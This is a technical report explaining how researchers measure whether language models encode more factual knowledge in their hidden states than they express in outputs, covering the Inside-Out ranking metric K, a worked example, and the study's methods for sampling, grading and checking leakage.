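# Measuring how much more language models know internally than they express on closed-book factual questions

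## What is being compared, and why it matters

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its training text contains many facts about people, places and products. One way to test whether the model knows those facts is to ask it a question, such as "Who is Umberto I of Italy married to?", without giving it anything to look the answer up in. Suppose it names the wrong queen. The numbers it computed while producing that reply might still, if read in the right way, rank the king's actual wife, Margherita of Savoy, above every other name. That would raise the question of whether the model knew the answer after all. Several research groups have looked for such cases. The best-known study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), scored large sets of possible answers once from the model's outputs and once from its internal numbers. The internal score was better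 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by 40% in relative terms on average across three models.

A closed-book question is one the model must answer without documents, search results or tools, so a correct reply has to come from its parameters, the numbers set during training. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares closed-book replies with replies to the same questions when the model is also given a passage that contains the answer, which it can copy. The gold answer is the one the dataset records as correct, and candidate answers are the possible answers that researchers score against each other.

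Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled account of what it would mean for a language model to know a fact. This report uses "know" as shorthand for a measurable ability to score right answers above wrong ones.

### From hidden states to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers, which each of the model's layers in turn revises based on the surrounding text. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) worked with two models of about seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

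The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q*, written P(a|q), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For example, if an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, then P(a|q) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

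The text a model writes depends on these probabilities and on the decoding method used to choose each token. Greedy decoding appends the most probable token at each step. Sampling divides every logit by a number called the temperature, recomputes the probabilities, and draws the next token at random in proportion to them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 2 flattens them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so unlikely tokens turn up more often, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

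A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1: *p* = σ(w·h + b). To train a probe, researchers run many questions through the model, each with a proposed answer attached, save the hidden states, and label each answer correct or incorrect. They then adjust the probe's weights until *p* is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The trained probe can then score answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

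An external score for a candidate answer uses only the model's output token probabilities. An internal score may use hidden states, and in practice it is nearly always the output of a probe. The two can differ even though the token probabilities are themselves computed from a hidden state, because the output step keeps only what bears on the next token. A probe can pick out a pattern that has little influence on that step, and can do so at an earlier layer. Such a pattern may not count as knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) warns that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, and *GRADE* (2026) points out that hidden states also carry information such as the length and style of the input.

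### Why one answer is poor evidence

The model might have named the wrong queen because of how the question was worded. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave models sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. For some relations, the results depended on the template, and the researchers concluded that such a test sets only a lower bound on what a model knows. Wording seems to affect recent models less. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models the same questions in phrasings close to the source text and in natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

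Decoding is harder to set aside. A model writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that places Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, in "the republic of Niger". Many descriptions of African countries begin with "the republic of", so the words are a plausible choice, but Morocco, a kingdom, no longer fits after them. Sampling adds randomness. A single output also hides near misses. In the largest set of facts that Petroni and colleagues used, the early model BERT ranked the right word first in about a third of cases and in its top ten in about 60%.

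A correct answer can also have several names, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the model's probability for that answer is split among them. Suppose a model gives "Margherita of Savoy" a probability of 0.25, "Queen Margherita" 0.20, and one wrong name 0.30. The most probable single string is wrong, although the two names for the correct person total 0.45.

A correct reply is also weak evidence. The model may have sampled it by luck, and a model that ranks "New York City" high but "NYC" below "Boston" has only part of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use the scores of many candidate answers instead of a single reply.

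### Generating, recognising and encoding

Someone who cannot come up with a name may still pick it out of a list. Language models show a similar split between generating an answer and recognising it. Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, and fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Across their facts GPT-5, for example, managed 82.9% of questions in the direction of the source text and 74% in the reverse direction. When the models had four options to choose from, the disadvantage disappeared: nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well. Some of what looked like missing knowledge was a failure to produce a name that the models could identify on sight. (A list of options does supply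 the name, of course, and rewards elimination and guessing.)

Here, a model encodes an answer if a probe can pick out the right answer from information in the model's hidden states, whatever the model generates or endorses. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model they show gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, but a linear probe on its hidden states rates "yes" as 90% likely to be incorrect. Calderon and colleagues use "encode" differently. They test outputs, and count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the original passage leading up to it.

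A model's ability to recognise correct answers belongs on the external side of the comparison, because its judgement of a proposed answer is an output. If a probe ranks answers better than P(a|q) does, the model may simply be better at recognising correct answers than at generating them, and a well-chosen prompt would show this without any access to hidden states. Knowledge counts as hidden in the sense of Gekhman and colleagues only if the internal score captures more of it than every external score does, including scores obtained by asking the model to judge an answer.

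Researchers studied the three abilities in roughly this order. Petroni and colleagues tested generation in 2019 by having models fill in blanks. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested recognition. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true", written P(True), as the score. In the same year Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, studied hidden states without using labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and searched for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions added up to one without both being close to a half. On average the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs.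 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network on the hidden states of statements labeled true or false. On topics absent from its training, the network was 71% to 83% accurate, depending on the model.

### True statements and known answers

Since then, researchers have disputed what such probes detect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the objection that the most prominent difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, once the difference in wording is removed, may not be knowledge. But even a probe that reliably sorts true statements from false ones would not settle the question about Umberto's wife, for two reasons.

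A model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. It could use dates alone to rule out Barack Obama as the spouse of a nineteenth-century king, without knowing who the spouse was. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A probe may flag that sentence because 34 is selenium's atomic number, or because 34 is large for a light element. Ruling out a wrong atomic number leaves few other options, whereas ruling out a wrong spouse leaves, in principle, everyone else who has ever lived.

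The other problem comes from pooling different questions. If a test set contained 100 true statements about famous people and 100 false statements about obscure people, a probe that detected only how familiar the subject was would classify all 200 correctly, but it could not rank two candidate answers to the same question. Real datasets are less lopsided, but the risk remains when the statements are a model's own answers, since models tend to be right about familiar things. Kadavath and colleagues had a related worry that a predictor they trained to estimate whether a model could answer a question might be learning how hard the question was in general.

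Gekhman and colleagues respond by ranking candidate answers to the same question. Their measure, K, is based on the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores above a plausible incorrect one. The question's difficulty and its subject's fame are the same for both answers, so they alone cannot determine which one the probe ranks higher. Features of the answers themselves, such as length, can still affect the ranking.

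### What hangs on the gap

The gap between what a model knows and what it expresses matters in practice because another procedure might recover facts that ordinary decoding misses. The simplest such procedure is to sample many answers and use a probe to select one. Gekhman and colleagues got more correct answers this way than with greedy decoding, although a probe can select only from the answers that were sampled.

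The comparison also matters for honesty. Kadavath and colleagues wanted systems that report their confidence faithfully, which requires a way to separate what a system knows from what it does not. Where that line falls depends on the test. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) bases it on the training data, defining an honest model as one that gives the gold answer if a training document contains the necessary information and otherwise replies "I don't know". A test on hidden states would sometimes give a different result, because a model can be trained on a document and retain nothing usable from it.

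A gap between a model's hidden states and its outputs does not by itself show that the model intends to deceive. Liu and colleagues compared probes of the hidden states with outputs in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. On two of the datasets, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence. The third, a collection of true and false assertions, had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, but the probe also made many errors of its own there. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. Because both models are small, these results are weak evidence about current systems.

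Gekhman and colleagues also mention the risk that undisclosed knowledge surfaces unexpectedly and reveals something sensitive. A developer might ask a model for a private person's details, get nothing, and conclude that the model never retained them. That conclusion is unsafe if hidden states can hold information that a thousand questions fail to bring out.

Closed-book tests in general would also understate what models hold. The extent is in dispute, partly among the same people. The study by Calderon and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, suggests that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts a model can produce in the right context. If so, the output tests are too narrow, and a wider range of prompts would recover much of what the probes find. The size of any measured gap therefore depends on which external scores the researchers tried and how good their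 probe was.

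## Defining knowledge as ranking, with a worked example

To compare a probe with an output score, researchers need a number that they can compute in the same way for both. Gekhman and colleagues start from facts written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They keep to relations with a single right object, and attach three sets to each triple:

- *Q* holds the question wordings, meaning all the ways to ask for the object, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?"
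- *Ã* holds the plausible answers, meaning every name for every entity of the object's type. For a capital, that includes "Paris", "London" and "The city of New York".
- *A* holds the correct answers, meaning the members of *Ã* that name the object itself, such as "Paris" and "The city of Paris".

A scoring function *S* takes a question and an answer and uses the model to return a number. It can be P(a|q), P(True) or the output of a probe. The researchers pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and check which of the two scores higher. For one wording *q*, K is the share of pairs that the correct answer wins:

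K(q; S) = (number of pairs in which S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

The K of the whole fact is the average over wordings, and K* marks a perfect result:

K(S) = average of K(q; S) over all q in *Q*

K*(S) = 1 if K(S) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A single lost pair under one wording reduces K* to 0. A function that assigned scores at random would win half its pairs on average, so the natural baseline for K is 0.5. Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as a loss. If *S* has its own parameters, as a probe does, researchers must not fit them on the fact under test, because K could then reflect what the probe learned from its training labels.

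On this definition a model has no single degree of knowledge, only a degree relative to a scoring method. Hidden knowledge is then a comparison between methods. Given a dataset of facts, a model has hidden knowledge of it if some internal score satisfies

average K(internal score) > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where both averages run over all the facts and Δ is a margin that excludes differences small enough to be noise. The internal score has to beat whichever external score does best over the whole dataset. It does not have to beat a fresh choice of external score for each question. In their own study Gekhman and colleagues used a significance test to decide whether a difference was large enough. They also used only one wording per question, so the averaging over wordings plays no part in their results.

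### Who makes the Volvo B58?

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the measure with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the gold answer is "Volvo Buses". But "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model tends towards BMW. The six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives the four scores for each candidate. The length-normalised form adjusts P(a|q) for the number of tokens in the answer.

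| Candidate answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
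| **Pairs won** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| **K\*** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under P(a|q), "Volvo" ranks below "BMW" and above the other three incorrect answers. "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so three pairs are ordered correctly. Length normalisation raises the scores of longer answers. It lifts "BMW Group" to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, so one fewer pair is ordered correctly. Both results are below the 0.5 that random scores would average, because the model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer.

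P(True) does much better, ranking five of the eight pairs correctly. It scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and Stellantis, an unrelated carmaker, but ties it with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and a tie doesn't count as correct. It scores "Volvo" above "BMW engines" and Stellantis but below "BMW" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly because its lowest score for a correct answer, 0.080 for "Volvo", is above its highest score for an incorrect one, 0.065 for "BMW Group".

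The best external K is therefore 0.625, and the relative gap for this question is (1 − 0.625) / 0.625 = 0.6, or 60%. Since K cannot exceed 1, this is the largest gap possible with an external K of 0.625. If the best external K were 0.9, the gap could be at most 11%, so relative gaps tend to be smaller when external K is high.

The probe's highest score is only 0.465. If we read its scores as probabilities and accepted answers above 0.5, we would reject all six candidates, including the two correct ones. With the same cut-off for P(True), we would accept both correct answers but also "BMW" and "BMW Group". Each method thus classifies four of the six candidates correctly, but K is 1 for the probe and 0.625 for P(True). K depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or halving every score would not change it. The probe scores "Volvo" slightly above "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" far above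 "Stellantis", but both pairs count equally towards K.

Small changes to the example change the results considerably. If the tie earned half a point, K for P(True) would be 5.5/8, and the gap would fall from 60% to 45%. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, and the researchers added it by hand because it was the gold answer. Without it, there would be four pairs, of which P(a|q) would rank three correctly, P(True) two, and the probe all four. P(a|q) would then be the best external score, and the gap would be 33%. K also treats different names for the same company as separate answers. Three of the four incorrect candidates are variants of BMW, so six of the eight pairs test much the same confusion.

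A perfect score here could also be luck. Six candidates form 15 possible pairs, so random scores would have a 1 in 15 chance of ranking the two correct answers highest. Gekhman and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and their evidence for hidden knowledge comes from averages over many questions.

### Why the ranking stays within one question

K is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure for classifiers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For the candidates of a single question with no ties, AUC and K are equal. But researchers usually compute AUC on a whole dataset at once, so nearly all the pairs compare answers to different questions. With 100 questions that each had two correct and four incorrect candidates, there would be 200 × 400 = 80,000 pairs, and only 800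 of them, or 1%, would compare answers to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far pooled and within-question figures can differ, using two questions with ten responses each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 because ties earn half a point, while K would be 0 because it gives ties no credit.

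Real probes show a milder version of the same effect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer would be correct. One of their test sets was EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' questions. On that set, the probe's pooled AUC for Qwen3-14B was 0.913, but its AUC among answers to the same question was 0.700. For Ministral-3-8B the two figures were 0.902 and 0.672. On TriviaQA, the figures for Qwen3-14B were 0.948 and 0.743. Most of the probe's apparent ability to spot correct answers was an ability to spot questions that the model could answer. The drop shows how much pooling can inflate a probe's AUC. It is poor evidence about how well the *Inside-Out* probe ranks answers, because that probe reads the question and answer together, whereas this one reads the hidden state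 just before the model writes its answer.

A confidence method can be perfectly calibrated and still not tell two answers to the same question apart. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that this would happen if the method gave every answer the model's success rate on questions of that kind. They found something close to this across nine models and four reasoning datasets. The method with the lowest calibration error, which asks the model for a plain 0 or 1, picked the correct response in only 52.2% of within-question pairs. P(True) had six times the calibration error but picked the correct response in 62.3% of pairs.

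Taubenfeld and colleagues propose a within-question measure that is almost the same as K, and the two papers share an author. The measures differ in how they weight questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the within-question pairs from all questions, so with 30 responses per question, a question with 15 correct responses contributes 225 pairs and a question with one correct response contributes 29. Averaging K over questions gives both the same weight, which suits a study of individual facts because the questions with few correct answers are often the most interesting.

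Other definitions lead to different gaps. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) defines a model's knowledge of whether an item is valid by how well a linear classifier can predict validity from its hidden states, and its expression of that knowledge by how well one can predict validity from its answer. The paper estimates both with AUC. One model answered YES on all 1,703 trials, so its answers carried no information about validity, but probes could still separate valid items from invalid ones. Gekhman and colleagues' test is stricter because it also treats the probability of each YES as an output. If that probability was higher for valid items, an external score could use it to separate them from invalid ones.

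K also differs from the chance that the top-ranked answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues compare two imaginary models, each ranking two correct and three incorrect answers, which form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The first model puts one correct answer first and the other last. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, for a K of 0.5, and its top answer is right. The second model puts an incorrect answer first and the two correct ones next. It orders four pairs correctly, for a K of 0.67, but its top answer is wrong. (The paper mistakenly divides by ten instead of six, which does not affect the comparison.) The researchers accept this difference between K and top-answer accuracy because a model that grades other people's answers has to recognise every phrasing of the right one.

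K is related to the success of sampling many answers and keeping the top-ranked one. If each comparison were independent, a correct answer would beat *m* incorrect ones with probability K to the power *m*. With a K of 0.9 and ten incorrect answers, that is about 35%. But real comparisons are not independent. For example, a correct answer that always ranked second of eleven would also have a K of 0.9 but would never be kept.

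### One internal score against every external one

The internal and external sides of the definition of hidden knowledge need different kinds of evidence. On the internal side, one good score is enough. Gekhman and colleagues do not look for the best possible probe, since any probe that outperforms the external scores shows that the information is there, and a better one could only widen the gap. The best internal score can never be worse than the best external one, because the model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, and an internal score can repeat that computation. The open question is whether the internal side is better by a meaningful amount.

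External knowledge is defined over every score that anyone could compute from the model's token probabilities, under any prompt and in any combination, so no study can try them all. *Inside-Out* includes the three in the table in its main comparison and reports that asking the model to state its confidence as a number did poorly in early trials. On the Volvo question, using only P(a|q) and its length-normalised form would have given a relative gap of (1 − 0.375) / 0.375, or 167%. Adding P(True) cut it to 60%, and another prompt might cut it further. A measured gap may therefore be too large because a better external score exists, or too small because the probe is imperfect, and the definition can't be used to tell which error is bigger.

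The phrase "every external score" raises a further difficulty if taken literally. Although the probability of any one token discards most of the final hidden state, the full list of probabilities over the vocabulary keeps most of it. A model multiplies this state by a matrix to get the logits, so the logarithm of the ratio between two token probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. With enough of these ratios, one can solve for the state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the full output probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. Anyone could therefore rewrite a linear probe on that state as a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which would make it an external score under the literal definition. Probes in *Inside-Out* do only slightly worse at the last layers than at the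 best one, so on this reading much of the hidden knowledge might not count as hidden.

The definition makes more sense if "external" means what a person could learn by prompting the model and reading the probability of an answer or a verdict. Gekhman and colleagues apply it this way. But unlike the three external scores, the probe both has access to hidden states and has been trained on labeled answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

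### What K leaves out

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare how researchers talk about language models with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy in *Defining Knowledge*. The simplest definition is true belief, and they say a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. K is a graded version of that idea. However, their full version of true belief also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. For example, they ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

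K does not test whether the model knows related facts. A model could have a K of 1 for the maker of the Volvo B58 and still rank "car" above "bus" when asked what kind of vehicle it is. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this omission, noting that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, and they leave related facts to future work. A correct ranking is enough for recovering a name that ordinary decoding misses, but it is weaker evidence that the model's overall knowledge of the bus is accurate.

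Another of the five definitions requires a justification, which Fierro and colleagues suggest a model might supply through a written rationale or a trace back to its training data. K depends only on the ranking, not on how the score produces it. If a probe preferred longer company names, it would rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" because of length alone, and the pair would still count as correct in K.

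The basic definition also ignores strings that are not plausible answers, such as "#%". In an appendix, Gekhman and colleagues add a condition that sets K to 0 if any such string outscores any plausible answer, and say that reasonable scores should always pass. P(a|q) would probably fail a strict reading of this condition, because their prompt for two of the models allows the reply "None" when the model cannot answer, and that reply may well be more probable than an unusual phrasing of the right name.

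Both measures take the correctness labels as given, but K* is much more sensitive to labeling errors. If a grader had wrongly marked "BMW" as correct in the Volvo example, three candidates would be marked correct and three incorrect, giving nine pairs. The probe would score the candidate marked correct higher in seven of them. Its K would drop from 1 to 0.78, and its K* from 1 to 0. Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure for this reason.

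## Choosing questions, collecting candidate answers and labelling them

K is defined over all plausible answers to a question and all correct ones. Nobody can list either set in full, so Gekhman and colleagues approximate both. They choose questions whose answers are easy to check, take each model's wrong answers from its own output, and use another model to grade the answers.

### Four relations out of 24

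The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built to test search systems. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They chose 24 common relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turned each fact into a question with a fixed template, such as "Who is [X] married to?" They drew the facts from a collection that pairs each one with a Wikipedia sentence stating it. This suits a closed-book test because a model has probably met the fact in training. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, and sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation for evaluation. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) reports 176,560 training questions and 22,075 test questions.

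Gekhman and colleagues sorted the 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it has a single form at a single level of detail. They judged seven relations too easy to guess and twelve too loosely defined, leaving five that met both criteria.

Questions about capital cities are too easy. There are only about 200 capitals, compared with billions of possible spouses, so a scoring method could rank the right capital highly just by ruling out cities in other countries. Questions about occupations and languages are worse, because the same answer fits many subjects and a model can do well by naming a common one.

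Birthplaces are hard to grade because true answers can differ in how specific they are. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", from the same dataset. The gold answer is Westcliff-on-Sea, but Essex and England are also true. If a grader rejects "Essex", a score that ranks it above "Westcliff-on-Sea" is marked wrong on that pair, even though both answers are true. If the grader accepts "England", the question becomes easy to guess. Yona and colleagues cite human evaluations in which such differences in detail account for roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between string matching and human graders.

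The five relations that pass are spouse, child, author, manufacturer and record label. Gekhman and colleagues dropped child because its questions draw on much the same knowledge as those about spouse, and running each extra relation takes a lot of compute.

The remaining four still have some of the birthplace problem. Companies have parents and subsidiaries, which is why both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" counted as correct for the Volvo B58. People remarry, and musicians change labels. The researchers removed questions with more than one gold answer, but that only helps where the dataset lists all the correct answers. They also removed duplicates and questions that contain their own gold answer. The Volvo question passed this last filter because it contains "Volvo" but not the full gold answer, "Volvo Buses".

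They drew 500 test questions per relation from what was left, or 2,000 in all. After grading, they set aside a tenth for development. That left 1,770 test questions for Llama-3-8B, 1,683 for Mistral-7B and 1,735 for Gemma 2 9B, the three open-weight models in the main study.

### A thousand guesses and one insertion

For a spouse question, the plausible wrong answers include nearly everyone alive. A random draw from them would produce names that any score could reject, which would hide the differences between scores. Suppose a question has one correct answer and five tempting wrong ones. An external score ranks the correct answer above three of the five, for a K of 0.6, and a probe ranks it above all five, for a K of 1. The relative gap is 67%. If we add 995 random strangers whom both scores place at the bottom, the external K rises to 998/1,000 and the gap shrinks to 0.2%, even though both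 scores rank the original six answers as before.

Studies of true and false statements face a similar difficulty. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that synthetic sets of such statements are unrealistic, so they use plausible and model-generated falsehoods instead.

Gekhman and colleagues take the wrong answers from the model under test. They prompt it to reply with the entity alone, record one greedy answer, and sample 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. Every wrong answer is therefore likely enough under the model to appear among these outputs. A random list of companies might well have missed "BMW" as a candidate for the Volvo B58. But each model supplies its own wrong answers, so two models with the same K were scored on different sets of candidates.

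A thousand samples are enough to find nearly every answer the model is at all likely to give. If an answer has a probability of 0.01, the chance that all 1,000 samples miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. For an answer with a probability of 0.001, the chance is 37%. Later samples add little. For Mistral on the author relation, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. In a smaller run on Qwen3-32B, the researchers were limited to 200 samples per question, which would miss an answer with a probability of 0.01 about 13% of the time.

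However, K gives a very rare answer the same weight as the model's most likely one, and the last 200 samples may still have turned up new, very rare names. The flattening curve shows that more sampling would seldom find an answer the model is likely to give, but it doesn't show that K had stopped changing.

On average, the model's samples did not include the gold answer for 64% of questions. For 8% of questions, the model gave the right entity under another name, as with "Volvo", and for the other 56% it produced no correct answer. Without a correct candidate there are no pairs to compare, so Gekhman and colleagues add the gold answer by hand whenever the model has not sampled it.

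This insertion strongly affects the results because, in more than half of the questions, K is the share of the model's wrong guesses that rank below an inserted answer the model never wrote. P(a|q) is bound to do badly on those questions, because the model's own probabilities determined which wrong guesses became candidates. The inserted answer also follows Wikidata's naming style, whereas the other candidates are in the model's wording.

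### Grading with a second model

To label each distinct answer, Gekhman and colleagues accept exact matches with the gold answer and pass the rest to a judge model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. They chose this judge because it is larger than the three models in the main study and comes from a different family. If they kept it for the Qwen3-32B run, the judge would be smaller than the model it was judging and from the same family.

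Simply asking the judge for a verdict did not work well enough, even when it reasoned first. The researchers instead gave it a short procedure to follow, with a version for each relation. For spouses it runs as follows:

1. If the gold answer is not a person, report a faulty gold answer and stop.
2. If the proposed answer is not a person, mark it incorrect and stop.
3. If both answers refer to the same person, mark the proposed answer correct and stop.
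4. Check that the answers refer to two different people. If they do, mark the proposed answer incorrect. Otherwise, report an error.

The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore misspellings, abbreviations and hedging. If the gold answer is "Margherita of Savoy", "Queen Margherita" should pass at step 3. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allows the reply "None", which should fail at step 2 and count as an incorrect candidate. Sometimes the judge's reasoning reached the right conclusion but its final letter was wrong. Simple text rules can catch many of these errors, for example by flagging a verdict of "correct" when the word "different" appears under step 4.

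If the judge returns an error for any answer, the researchers discard the whole question rather than just that answer, because the candidates are meant to represent the full set of plausible answers. This filter seems to explain why each model has fewer than 2,000 questions in its test and development sets combined. Llama's sets lost 32 questions, Gemma's 70 and Mistral's 128.

They also discard about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct, so there was no wrong answer to rank below a correct one. The counts above are less than 8% below the original totals, so they must not include this cut, and the averages of K probably cover about 1,600 questions per model. The excluded questions are the ones the model answers most reliably. The researchers note that they could instead have set K to 1 for these questions, which would have raised every score's average and narrowed the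 relative gap.

### How often the judge is wrong

The researchers checked the judge by labeling 1,080 answers themselves. Incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 16 correct ones. The researchers therefore split the answers into exact matches, other answers that the judge accepted, and answers that it rejected. They treated exact matches as correct without checking, labeled examples from the other two groups, and weighted the results by each group's actual share of the answers.

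The published rates for the spouse relation allow a rough reconstruction of the counts. Out of 10,000 answers, about 109 are correct, and exact matching finds 21 of them. The judge accepts another 92, of which 88 are correct, and rejects the remaining 9,887. Together, the two steps accept 113 answers, of which 109 are correct, so their precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is 96%.

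The weighting matters most for recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Suppose the researchers had checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers and found one correct answer among the rejected ones. Scaled up to all 9,887 rejected answers, that 1% would be about 99 answers, so the grader would have missed nearly half of all the correct ones and its recall would be 52%. Without weighting, the error would look trivial.

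In fact they found no wrongly rejected answers, which gives the judge a recall of 100% on all four relations.

| Relation | Judge precision | Judge recall | Exact-match precision | Exact-match recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Author | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 35.0% |
| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 100% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |

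Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that the true recall is probably slightly below 100%, but their check cannot rule out a larger shortfall. Even if all 1,080 labeled answers had come from the rejected group, finding no mistakes among them would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 0.3%. In the spouse example, that rate would mean about 27 missed answers and a recall of 80%.

The judge is still far better than exact matching, which misses between 60% and 81% of correct answers. Exact matching does well only on overall accuracy, where it scores above 98% on every relation, but a grader that rejected every spouse answer would do almost as well, at 98.9%. Exact matching would also distort K, because correct answers under another name would be labelled incorrect. In the Volvo example, it would accept only "Volvo Buses". P(True) would then rank four of five pairs correctly instead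 of five of eight, and the relative gap would fall from 60% to 25%.

### Where to look for faults

If the gold answer is wrong, a judge that compares other answers with it can label them wrongly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate how many parameters closed models have, audited its harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources. The audit led to four corrections, including the founding year of Makran Medical College, which Wikidata gave as 2015 and Wikipedia as 2017. It also removed questions that credited a sculpture to the foundry that cast it. The judge in *Inside-Out* would catch few errors of this kind, because it only checks that the gold answer is the right type of thing. For example, it would accept a former wife as the gold answer to a question about someone's current wife, because both are people. A search for such errors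 could start with questions where the probe and P(True) both rank the same "incorrect" answer first.

The training and test questions must not share facts, and an overlap is easy to miss in questions about marriage. For example, a training question about who Margherita of Savoy married reveals the answer to the test question about Umberto. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appear in the test set, and for spouses they removed cases where the subject in one set is the answer in the other. They say that no subjects or objects overlap between the sets, but the filters they list would not by themselves prevent the same record label from being an answer in both.

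They tested for leakage by training classifiers on only the text of the questions and answers, represented either as weighted word counts or as the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens. The classifiers reached 96% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data. On test questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, they scored between 49% and 51%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on hidden states reached 64%. If the training set had revealed many test answers, the text classifiers should have scored at least slightly above chance.

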